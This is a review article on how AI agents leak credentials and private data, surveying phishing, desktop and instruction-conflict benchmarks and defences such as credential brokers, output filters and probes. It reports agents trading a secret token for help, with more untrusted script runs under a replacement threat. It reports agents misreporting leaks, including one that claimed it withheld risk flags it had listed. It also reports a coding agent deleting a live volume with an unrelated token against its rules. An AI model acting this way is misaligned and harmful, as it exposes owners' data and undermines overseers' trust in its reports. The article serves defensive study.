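| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked in both settings. When the user supplied the link, even the model that leaked least sent data to the wrong destination in a fifth of the phishing cases. Agents often gave away more than the password, because some fake sites had a second page after the login with fields for identity or financial details, and agents that had logged in filled in that page too.

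Agents leaked less when they were only sorting an inbox, but they also acted on fewer genuine messages. The researchers treat this as a loss of usefulness, which is debatable because the user had asked for a sorted inbox, not a login. The 88.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how seldom it acted on its own, and some owners would want that restraint.

### Which warning signs the agents missed

In the directed setting, when a page had the right address but an unencrypted connection, all seven models sent data in at least 81% of cases. The data goes to the real service rather than an impostor, but anyone on the network in between can read it. These cases make up a large part of the better models' leak totals. Without them, the leak rate would be about 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.8.

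Addresses with the right name but the wrong ending also had high leak rates, from 34% to 75%. The benchmark may exaggerate this problem. In half of the directed scenarios the agent had no official address for comparison, and it could not have learned one in training because the services are fictional. A model might do better with a well-known bank, but a small company's payment portal is closer to the benchmark's conditions.

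Heeding a certificate warning requires no such knowledge, but the models still differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 never leaked after a warning, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked in 56% of cases.

GPT-5-mini leaked in exactly 37.5% of cases for five of the eight warning signs. That is also the share of scenarios in which the agent had no official address and the user had not asked it to check the link. The match suggests that the address itself had little effect on GPT-5-mini, which accepted almost any link unless someone told it to check.

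### What guidance changed

The researchers compared four conditions in the directed setting: no guidance, general advice to act safely, an instruction to compare the page's address with the official one, and a tool that does this comparison. The table gives leak rates, with false refusals in brackets.

| Model | No guidance | General advice | Compare addresses | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
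| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% (25.5%) | 23.4% (24.0%) | 12.5% (1.0%) | 12.5% (4.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% (18.8%) | 53.6% (7.8%) | 12.0% (0.0%) | 12.5% (0.0%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% (0.0%) | 59.4% (0.0%) | 25.0% (0.5%) | 14.1% (0.0%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% (25.0%) | 70.3% (21.9%) | 22.4% (1.6%) | 18.8% (1.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% (14.1%) | 75.5% (14.1%) | 20.3% (7.8%) | 20.3% (1.6%) |
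| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% (3.1%) | 85.9% (3.1%) | 54.7% (0.0%) | 39.1% (4.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% (5.2%) | 88.5% (6.8%) | 71.9% (15.6%) | 62.5% (23.4%) |

General advice did little to reduce leaks, and two models leaked more with it. The instruction to compare addresses reduced leaks for every model, by more than half for the five commercial ones, and most models also refused fewer genuine requests. But the researchers supplied the official address along with the instruction, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the instruction and how much from having the address.

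The two Claude models' remaining leaks probably happened almost entirely on unencrypted pages. These pages make up 12.5% of the phishing cases, and both models leaked at almost exactly that rate. The instruction mentions only the domain, so an agent that follows it literally will log in to an unencrypted page at the right address.

The user's wording also mattered. When the user asked the agent to check the link before logging in, GPT-5-mini leaked in 9.4% of cases, down from 59.9% with a neutral request, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%. Much of that rise comes from the design of the test, although the researchers present it as a drawback of caution. An agent told to proceed only if it is sure, and given no official address, is right to stop. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 51.6% of genuine requests with the cautious wording, but its results by type of guidance show that it refused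 very few when it had a way to check.

Unlike the scammer's urgency in the previous section, urgency from the user made six of the seven models leak less often than they did with a neutral request. For Claude Sonnet 5, the leak rate fell from 32.8% to 17.2%. Perhaps models respond to a rushed login request as they would to a scam, even when it comes from their own user.

Guidance had less consistent effects on agents sorting an inbox. The instruction to compare addresses cut Claude Sonnet 5's false refusals from 78.1% to 32.3% and left its leak rate at 2.1%. A policy that let the agent enter account data only on the account's official domain reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2%, but raised its false refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%.

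Without a policy to guide it, GPT-5.6-luna gave data to the attacker in 43.8% of phishing cases and submitted a form in only 12.5% of genuine cases. With the policy, it gave data to the attacker in 12.5% of phishing cases and submitted a form in 59.4% of genuine ones.

### Getting to the real site

A phishing email may ask the user to pay a bill that really is due. To test whether agents could handle such cases, the researchers built another 1,024 scenarios, most of which combined a phishing email with a task the user really needed done. The agent could find the real site through a full login address stored with the account data, or through an older, legitimate email that showed only the company's domain. It succeeded if it sent the right password to the real site and nothing to the fake one.

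The main results cover the 672 cases in which success was possible.

| Model | Reached the real site safely | Leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 27.7% | 10.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5% | 29.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.1% | 7.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 5.7% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

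Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest recovery rate, 0%, but it never leaked. In a more detailed count, which includes 96 cases with no safe route to the site, it flagged the request in 722 of 768 runs. An owner who hears about a suspicious email and an unpaid bill can deal with both, and may prefer this to an agent that logs in to a bank unasked. The headline recovery rate does not distinguish flagging the message from ignoring it, which Gemini 3.6 Flash did in 559 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 397.

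The agents found the real site more easily when they had its full address. GPT-5-mini succeeded 38.1% of the time with the address and 17.3% when it had to work from an old email. The policy on account data raised Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate from 2.2% to 34.4% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 15.6% to 8.5%. In 35 runs, Qwen leaked to the fake site and also logged in to the real one. The leak came before the real login in 23 of those runs and after it in 12. An owner who saw only the successful login would have no reason to change the password.

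### Ordinary tasks on a desktop

CredLeakBench gives the agent a simplified browser. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a whole Linux desktop using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks in 12 categories, and each task starts with a harmless instruction from the user.

In some tasks, including 64 that involve a phishing page, the danger is already on the screen. In others, the agent causes harm by doing what the user asked. For example, a user who doesn't realise that a document contains credentials may ask the agent to forward it to someone outside the company. Sending a log to an outside support forum for help with a fault carries the same risk. The request is sensible and the recipient may be honest, but the log may contain a token that neither the user nor the agent has looked for.

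The researchers counted only completed harm, so an agent could open a phishing page and still pass if it submitted no personal information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 75.0% of the phishing tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 57.8%. Six open models each failed at least 98.4% of them and never explicitly refused a task in the whole benchmark. Over all 300 tasks, Sonnet failed 73.0% and Opus failed about 48%.

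These rates are higher than the chance of failure on a single attempt, because each agent tried every task three times and failed the task if any run was harmful. If the runs were independent, an agent with a 37% chance of failing each time would fail about 75% of tasks. Both Claude models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the results are better evidence of the kind of mistake agents make than of how often current agents make it.

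The failure rate dropped substantially when Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make the harmful purpose explicit. The models were better at recognising harm stated in the request than harm they had to infer from the situation. The researchers also found that agents are mostly cautious in their first few steps and seldom become cautious again later. But an agent forwarding a document, for example, may have to open several windows before it can see that anything is wrong.

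Dividing the work among several agents made the results worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 96.9% of the phishing tasks in CoAct-1, a system in which one copy of the model plans the work and another carries it out. The researchers attribute this to the planner splitting a task into small pieces that look harmless on their own. In their tests, Sonnet could not work out the user's original intention from the pieces.

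Sonnet also had at most 15 steps when it worked alone, while CoAct-1 allowed up to 25. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents having more steps to finish a harmful task, although splitting the task probably matters too.

### Help in exchange for a token

In all these tests, the agent had to notice something wrong with a page, a file or a recipient. In an experiment by the AI Alignment Foundation and AE Studio, a company that researches AI alignment, the agents knew exactly what they had to protect.

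The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026) describes the set-up, an internal hackathon with nine coding agents. Each agent had to repair a faulty pricing service and held an access token that it had been clearly told was confidential. It could visit a message board where 24 other bots had the solution, but it had to hand over the token and run a setup script before they would share it.

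The agents posted the token in 15% of 181 runs and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary message board, the figures were 2% and 0%. The difference suggests that the offer of help caused most of the leaks.

The board could openly request the token in exchange for a solution, without impersonating anyone. An agent stuck on a bug had a reason to agree, because fixing the bug was its task and protecting the token was only a restriction on how to do it. A human contractor might be tempted in the same way, but would probably ask why getting a fix for a pricing bug required handing over a password.

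Some agents received a warning that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that received no warning. Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, calls this a doubling, a slight overstatement since the increase is about 80%. The published rates measure how often agents ran untrusted code and do not show whether the threat made them more likely to post the token.

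GPT-6.1-Sol did not leak the token in any of its 50 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, two cheaper models, accounted for a large share of the leaks. If the 50 runs were part of the 181, the other models posted the token in about a fifth of theirs. Fifty runs without a leak are encouraging but do not prove that GPT-6.1-Sol is immune, because a model with a 5% chance of leaking in each run would complete 50 independent runs without a leak about 8% of the time.

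According to 24 Канал, only eight of the 43 agents that gave away the token told their users without being asked, and the rest confirmed it when asked directly. Agents disclosed 15 of 117 script runs unprompted and admitted 109 when questioned. These totals are too high for the 181 runs alone, since 15% of 181 is about 27, so they must include other versions of the experiment or contain an error.

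If the proportions are roughly right, an owner who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed about four disclosures in five. The agents seldom lied when questioned, but the researchers knew which question to ask. It would take little effort to ask an agent at the end of each task whether it had shared any credentials.

The experiment was a short hackathon with a board designed to extract the token, so the 15% figure does not estimate how often agents trade secrets in ordinary work. 24 Канал reports that the researchers took the idea from a real incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised forums and stole credentials.

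### Moltbook and messages between agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and message each other. In early 2026, a fault in its database exposed private messages, some of which contained access keys that agents had sent each other.

Two separate things had gone wrong. An agent that sends its owner's key to another agent with no right to it has leaked the key, even if the site is secure. The database fault then let outsiders read the message. In the formula from the first section, the agent's decision to write the key affects e, while the fault raises d, the chance that an unauthorised reader gets it. A count of the keys found in the database would be a poor measure of how agents behave, because it would also include any keys that the site itself stored for its users and no agent had disclosed.

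Simulations can let researchers study agents' behaviour separately from a site's security. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a network modelled on Moltbook, where thousands of agents interacted in communities over a simulated month. The agents violated privacy more often in multi-turn social exchanges than in response to a single question. This agrees with the hospital audit in the previous section, where follow-up questions drew out far more information than separate ones. Following up is normal on a social network, so an agent can end up in such a conversation without anyone having planned an attack.

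Moltbook's operators could close the database to outsiders, but that would not retrieve a key that another agent had already received and perhaps saved in its memory or logs. As with keys copied into forks, the owner has to cancel the key, and can do so only after learning that their agent sent it.

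## Defences that rely on the model's judgement or on checking its output

Most operators first try to stop the agent from leaking a key, and cancel the key only as a last resort. They can give the model rules about what to keep private, train it to judge requests better, or inspect its output before anyone else reads it. Rules and training lower e in the formula from the first section, the chance that the model writes out the secret. Output checks lower d, the chance that the secret reaches an unauthorised reader. None of these defences changes r, because the agent still holds the secret.

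### Written rules

The easiest defence to add is a few lines in the system prompt that say what the agent must not reveal. In February 2026 a developer gave an OpenClaw agent an email address, posted the address on the forum Hacker News and challenged people to extract a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the agent received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, with no leak. By June, 6,000 attempts had still produced no leak, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

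This record is impressive, but nobody ran the same agent without the rule, so it doesn't show that the rule was responsible. Most attackers sent single messages instead of building on the agent's replies. After a few hundred attacks, the agent also began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, which wouldn't be acceptable in a real support agent. The same model did leak in some of SafeClawArena's tasks, where the requests looked like ordinary work.

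*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured how much the wording of a rule matters. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asks the model to break the operator's rule. In others, text returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page, contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The table shows how often the models kept to the operator's rule or the user's task.

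| Wording of the system prompt | Conflict with a user | Wording of the system prompt | Conflict with tool text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 78.3% | No warning about tools | 63.4% |
| Rule that also tells the model to ignore attempts to override it | 93.2% | Brief warning | 69.3% |
| The same, with a scripted refusal | 85.0% | Detailed warning | 76.2% |

The drop to 85.0% may not mean more violations, because to pass at that level, a model also had to give the scripted refusal. The averages cover all kinds of rules, including those about format and topic. For disclosure rules alone, across all levels of wording, models followed the rule 82.0% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it and 80.3% when tool text did.

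The benefit of a warning varies widely by model. Grok 4.20 resisted tool text in 31.0% of cases without a warning and 88.9% with the detailed one. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5% with every prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% even without a warning.

Specific rules seem to work better than general ones. In *CredLeakBench*, an instruction to compare web addresses helped far more than advice to act safely. But a rule is easy to get around if the request doesn't look like a violation. Varonis's stricter instructions didn't prevent either of the leaks to supposed colleagues.

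Rules can also make an agent less useful. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 invented tasks in which an agent had to write a message from a mixture of relevant and private material. A prompt that stressed privacy cut the share of GPT-5.5's replies with a leak from 23.3% to 14.5%, and the model left out needed information about as often as before. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of replies with a leak fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but the share that left out needed information rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. The researchers had selected tasks on which other models leaked, so these rates are higher than an ordinary workload would produce.

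CIMemories, an earlier study quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), found a worse trade-off. Models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. An operator therefore can't conclude much from trying a new rule once and seeing no leak.

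### Training a model to rank instructions

A written rule works only if the model gives it more weight than the request. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. Explaining the ranking in the prompt is a weak substitute. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites one benchmark where this helped little, and another where models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking.

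Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express OpenAI's chain of command as a formula. The order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source allows. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in French, the model answers in French, because it can do so without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's.

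The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as never printing a certain password. Throughout training, another model without safety guardrails attacked it, adjusting its messages to find ones that worked. In some tasks the password was not confidential, and GPT-5 Mini failed if it refused to give it.

OpenAI then recruited 127 people and offered them bounties for breaking the rules in such tasks. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33).

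The training slightly reduced the general quality of the model's answers. On ordinary chat questions, its win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%. Training without the harmless-password tasks made the model slightly more robust, but it scored 0.83 for answering permitted requests, compared with 0.95 with them.

Ranking instructions helps only when they conflict. The bicycle shop never told its agent to keep payment tokens out of logs, so a request for the full log breaks no rule. Ranking also fails if the agent misjudges who is speaking, as Ash did when it accepted an impostor as its owner. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lack examples in which two instructions give the model conflicting goals. Training on such examples improved two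 small open models on unseen tasks.

### Contextual integrity and a request for a log

When no instruction covers a request, the model has to judge whether to share the information. Contextual integrity bases that judgement on five factors, which *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be shared).

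Suppose someone asks the bicycle shop's agent for the log of the failed refund.

| Part | The shop's owner asks | A stranger asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, acting for the shop | The same |
| Recipient | The person responsible for refunds | Someone with no role in the refund |
| Subject | Mainly the customer | The same |
| Type of information | Order details, error report, payment token, hospital stay | The same |
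| Condition | Use it only to find out why the payment failed | None |

The two requests differ only in the recipient and the condition, but these change what the agent should share. The agent should give the stranger nothing and the owner the error report and the order number. It should mask the working token and the customer's medical situation, because the owner doesn't need them to repair the payment tool. A filter that looks only at the type of information would treat the two requests alike.

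### The enterprise study

Fu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested this kind of judgement in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent collects material from sources such as emails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to someone on the user's behalf. In the standard version, the material includes four items that are essential to the message and four that would be improper to share with the recipient. They counted a violation if the agent disclosed at least one improper item. They also measured conveyance, the share of essential items the agent passed on.

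Violation rates for the nine models, all of which date from 2024 or 2025, ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, with GPT-5 at 27.8%. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes an agent negotiating the renewal of a software contract. The agent correctly gave the vendor the company's usage figures, but also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and a planned acquisition.

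Users can make such leaks more likely without meaning to. GPT-5 committed more violations when the user asked it to be thorough, and nearly twice as many as normal when the user listed sources to consult. It also passed on less of the essential information. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more essential information than smaller ones but also leaked more, perhaps because the smaller models overlooked sensitive details in long documents.

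The researchers then tested two defensive prompts on GPT-5. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut violations to 21.3% and conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. Asking the model to consider the roles of sender and recipient, and whether each item was appropriate, cut violations to 22.1% and conveyance to 84.9%. The violation rates differ by about one task, so the second prompt protected privacy about as well and preserved more useful work. But with either prompt, more than a fifth of tasks still had a violation. Fu told LeadDev that companies "cannot just trust the model itself".

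### Training models to judge disclosures

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about what to share, instead of only prompting them to do so. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which has a chapter on this approach, reports that about 700 invented examples were enough to reduce improper disclosure substantially on a separate benchmark while preserving useful work. The reward depends on whether the reply contains certain required and forbidden strings, so it can miss a paraphrase.

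Tamber and colleagues replaced these lists with human judgement. They asked 599 people to compare pairs of replies and mark which ones leaked private information or left out something important. During training, a judge model read their notes before scoring new replies to the same task. The researchers trained three small open models, and the table shows results for one of them and for GPT-5.5, which did not have this training.

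| Model | Leaked | Left out needed information | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on string lists | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with human notes | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Both kinds of training cut leaks by more than 40%, but the model left out needed information more often. Human notes reduced these omissions. Even with the notes, Qwen3-8B was far behind GPT-5.5. The study does not show how much a model that is already good at this would gain.

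### Why capability and safety need separate scores

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate in the enterprise study, but it passed on only 53% of the essential information. An agent that does less of its job has fewer chances to leak. Suppose one agent finishes 95% of its tasks and leaks in 20% of those, while another finishes 40% and leaks in 40% of those. If neither leaks during unfinished tasks, their overall leak rates are 19% and 16%. The second agent looks safer, although it is twice as likely to leak when it finishes a task.

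The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea designed a joint test with this problem in mind. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes the test, which gave three unnamed models 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker, such as processing a refund or copying a software configuration to a public repository. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model.

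The researchers wrote separate yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. A safety criterion might require that an email contain no API keys. If the agent never sent the email, they marked the criterion not applicable rather than passed.

Between 15% and 58% of runs met every correctness and safety criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked for the supplier's identity and prices. Two of the models met every correctness criterion in all of Singapore's runs of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe.

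When the Korean institute ran its own six tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria for one model did not apply, compared with 2.5% when Singapore ran the same tasks on the same model. Part of the gap may exist because Singapore excluded eight runs that reached a length limit. Even so, the model had fewer opportunities to fail in the Korean runs, which affects what their safety score is based on.

Some agents also misreported what they had done. In one refund task, an agent reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then listed them in its reply. Afterwards it wrote that it had handled the case without revealing them.

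*Capable but Careless* (2026) found a similar split among agents that operate a computer and completed more than 75% of their tasks. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, a difference that completion rates alone would not have shown.

### Checking the output for keys

An output check scans what the agent has written before the harness delivers it. The simplest kind uses pattern matching to find keys. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, so a short pattern can find a key that the operator has never seen. Pattern matching will miss an ordinary password, which has no particular format, and may flag a harmless string that looks like a key. A false alarm can delay or spoil a log that an engineer needs.

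An operator who knows the secrets can search the output for the exact strings instead. This rarely causes a false alarm if the keys are long and random. It would even catch a key inside a translated prompt, as long as the key itself stayed the same. But the list of secrets has to be complete, and a new token that first appears in an error report won't be on it unless the harness adds it.

Exact matching also fails if the model changes the string. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) cites research in which small rewordings and translation got text past such filters. A model could also spell a key backwards or encode it for the reader to decode. According to other work the paper cites, no filter that sees only the output can reliably stop this.

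Filters also have to cover every channel. In AgentLeak, an output filter nearly eliminated leaks in the visible answer but had no effect on leaks in internal channels. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that letting models reason for longer made their final answers more cautious but put more private data in the reasoning. If the harness logs that reasoning, checking only the answer will miss that data.

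A canary is a fake key that an operator puts next to a real one in a configuration file, so that exact matching can detect bulk disclosure. No task requires the fake key, so if it appears in a reply, the agent has probably copied the whole file. If someone tries to use it, a thief probably has the file. The canary won't help if someone asks the agent for one particular real key, and it prevents a leak only if the harness blocks any output that contains it. It hardly interferes with useful work, except when an agent picks the fake key by mistake and its task fails.

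### Private facts and second models

Private facts are harder to catch because they have no fixed form. The bicycle shop's agent could reveal that the customer is in hospital by mentioning a ward, a discharge date or her inability to sign for a parcel, and no list can cover every wording. Whether a sentence is a leak also depends on who reads it, since a courier might need the name of the ward to deliver the parcel.

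*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected credentials and explicit identifiers far better than contextual and behavioural information. A filter for keys has the same weakness, so it adds little protection for the information that agents handle worst.

A second model can review the output for meaning instead of matching strings. When Guo and colleagues added a reviewer to their trained model, human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from about 31 successes to 19. Part of that difference could be chance.

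Reviewers often disagree about what counts as a leak. Tamber and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and c is the share in which they would agree by chance. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human reviewers agreed on 78.4% of leak judgements. Chance alone would have produced about 51%, so kappa was 0.56.

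Four commercial models from Google and OpenAI averaged only 0.47 when they judged replies without help. The average rose to 0.71 when they could read people's judgements of other replies to the same task, but an operator won't have such judgements for a new request.

The reviewing model in the two institutes' test did much better, agreeing with human reviewers on 95.6% of criteria in the Korean sample and 99.3% in Singapore's. It mostly had to answer factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key. An operator can probably improve a reviewer by asking it narrow questions like these. Even with these questions, the model once credited an agent with protecting sensitive data that the agent had never opened.

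A reviewer adds the cost and delay of a model call to every output it checks. It also has to read the private material, so if another company runs the reviewer, that company receives a copy.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Raghav's October 2026 study tested whether a model's internal activity can reveal a leak before the agent writes it. In each conversation, one agent held a fake secret, such as a token for installing software, which its operator had told it never to share. A second agent openly asked for the secret, as a colleague might, for up to 20 rounds. The agents holding the secret ran on Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b, two open models whose internal values researchers can record.

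The main detector is a linear probe, which calculates a score

s = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers taken from inside the model after it has read its input and before it writes anything. The weights w and the constant b come from training on conversations in which the leaks are known. A score above a threshold raises an alarm. Raghav set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of calls to the model in conversations where nobody asked for the secret.

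On test conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. Because leaks are rare, only 24% of all flagged calls were real leaks.

False alarms add up over a conversation. The typical conversation in which the agent never gave in had 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of such conversations (1 − 0.95²³) would have at least one. The actual figure was 59%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends one reply for review, but not if it shuts down the agent. With a threshold strict enough to stop the agent in only about one in twenty of the conversations where it never gave in, the probe caught 26% of leaking conversations.

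The warning also comes late. Raghav measured how often a leaking call scored higher than a non-leaking one from the same scenario and round (50% is no better than guessing). In the development tests on Qwen3-32B, the figure was 96% for the call about to leak, 75% one call earlier, and 53% for predicting whether the conversation would ever leak.

Most of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled leaks, not from access to the model's internal activity. A simple classifier that used only the words of the latest message scored 96% on the test conversations, compared with the probe's 98%. An untrained commercial monitor caught only 26% of leaking calls at a similar rate of false alarms. The simple classifier's result is useful for operators of commercial models, who usually can't access the models' internal activity.

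The probe can't reliably distinguish a forbidden disclosure from a permitted one. When an agent shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe raised an alarm at least 97% of the time, whether or not the rules allowed sharing. It would therefore also flag an agent that gave a token to an authorised engineer.

All the secrets were also fixed strings, so exact matching would have caught them without the probe. Early warning would be more useful for reworded secrets and private facts, which Raghav did not test.

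## Defences that keep the secret or the route out of the model's reach

An operator can also prevent a leak by never giving the secret to the model. If the bicycle shop's agent cannot reach the payment token, r in the formula from the first section is zero for that token. The agent needs to read some private data, such as the customer's address, but the operator can lower d by restricting where the agent may send that data.

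### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate program that holds an agent's keys and adds them to its requests. With a broker, a refund at the bicycle shop would work like this:

1. The model writes a tool call for a refund through "payments", a label that stands for the payment service.
2. The harness passes the call to the broker, which runs where the agent's tools cannot read its memory or files.
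3. The broker checks the destination against the payment service's registered address, adds the token and sends the request.
4. The payment service replies to the broker.
5. The broker replaces any credential in the reply with a reference and passes the rest to the model.

The last step matters because a service can send a key back, as happened with the error report in the first section.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested the broker that their company, Corvic AI, runs in production. On 27 September 2026 they ran 16 checks from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it contained no key. They found no key in the environment variables or the usual credential files. They sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and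 none of the replies contained the key.

All 16 checks had the expected result, but this was a small test by the company that built the product. It also did not include a registered service that returns the key in an error message, so it provides little evidence of how well the broker cleans replies.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar broker for agents in healthcare, where an audit had found keys scattered across settings files. The broker runs beside each agent and limits how many requests the agent can send, how large they can be and where they can go.

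A broker holds many keys in one place, so a break-in there can expose them all. In June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face said it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets it stored for users' hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace their keys.

### An agent can misuse a key it cannot read

A broker keeps the key secret, but the agent can still do anything the key permits. If someone persuades the bicycle shop's agent to refund the wrong order, the broker adds the key to the request as it would for any other refund. Someone could also persuade the agent to fetch customer records through the broker and paste them into its reply.

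Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for planted instructions, and only from 20 to 15 for a key with too many permissions. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the small drop for over-broad keys makes sense because a broker does not change the permissions the issuing service gives a key.

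Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, describes an agent misusing an over-broad key with no attacker involved. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token allowed any operation.

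The deleted volume held live data, and PocketOS lost about three months of reservations and customer records until its hosting company restored them. The agent's rules forbade destructive commands that nobody had requested. Dodds, who writes for the broker product Kody, notes that with Kody the agent would have found no token in a file. But if the agent had been using the same token through a broker for its work, it could still have sent the deletion request.

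### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The bicycle shop could limit this damage with a token that permits one refund of up to 200 euros on the current customer's order and expires after ten minutes. Someone who talked the agent into misusing it could gain at most that refund, and a thief who copied it from a log the next day would gain nothing. The thieves in the Dragos study tested some stolen keys within hours, which would usually be too late for a ten-minute token.

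When several agents share a task, each should get only the permissions it needs for its part. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues short-lived tokens to enforce this. An agent can obtain a token for a helper, but that token can carry only permissions the agent already has. Each token is also tied to one agent's identity, so another program cannot use a copy. The broker checks these limits at every tool call without consulting a model.

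In a test of four attacks, including a stolen token and a compromised helper, every attack succeeded on an ordinary system and none succeeded with the broker. Four scenarios can show that the broker works as designed, but not how well it would resist attacks its designers did not consider.

*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) is a design that would keep a separate key for each service in hardware, where software cannot copy it. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and the system would record who had authorised each action. The statement and the record would help an investigator work out whether an agent had acted within its instructions.

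Narrow tokens give little protection if the agent can still reach older, broader ones. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that an agent can also act through keys it finds in configuration files, logs and logged-in command-line sessions. The PocketOS agent did this. An operator who issues narrow credentials therefore also has to find and remove old keys on the agent's machine.

### Logs that leave out the secrets

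A harness should redact secrets before writing them to a log, because anyone who opens an unredacted log gets the secrets. A broker makes this easier because it can give the harness the keys it manages, so the harness can redact any text that matches them exactly.

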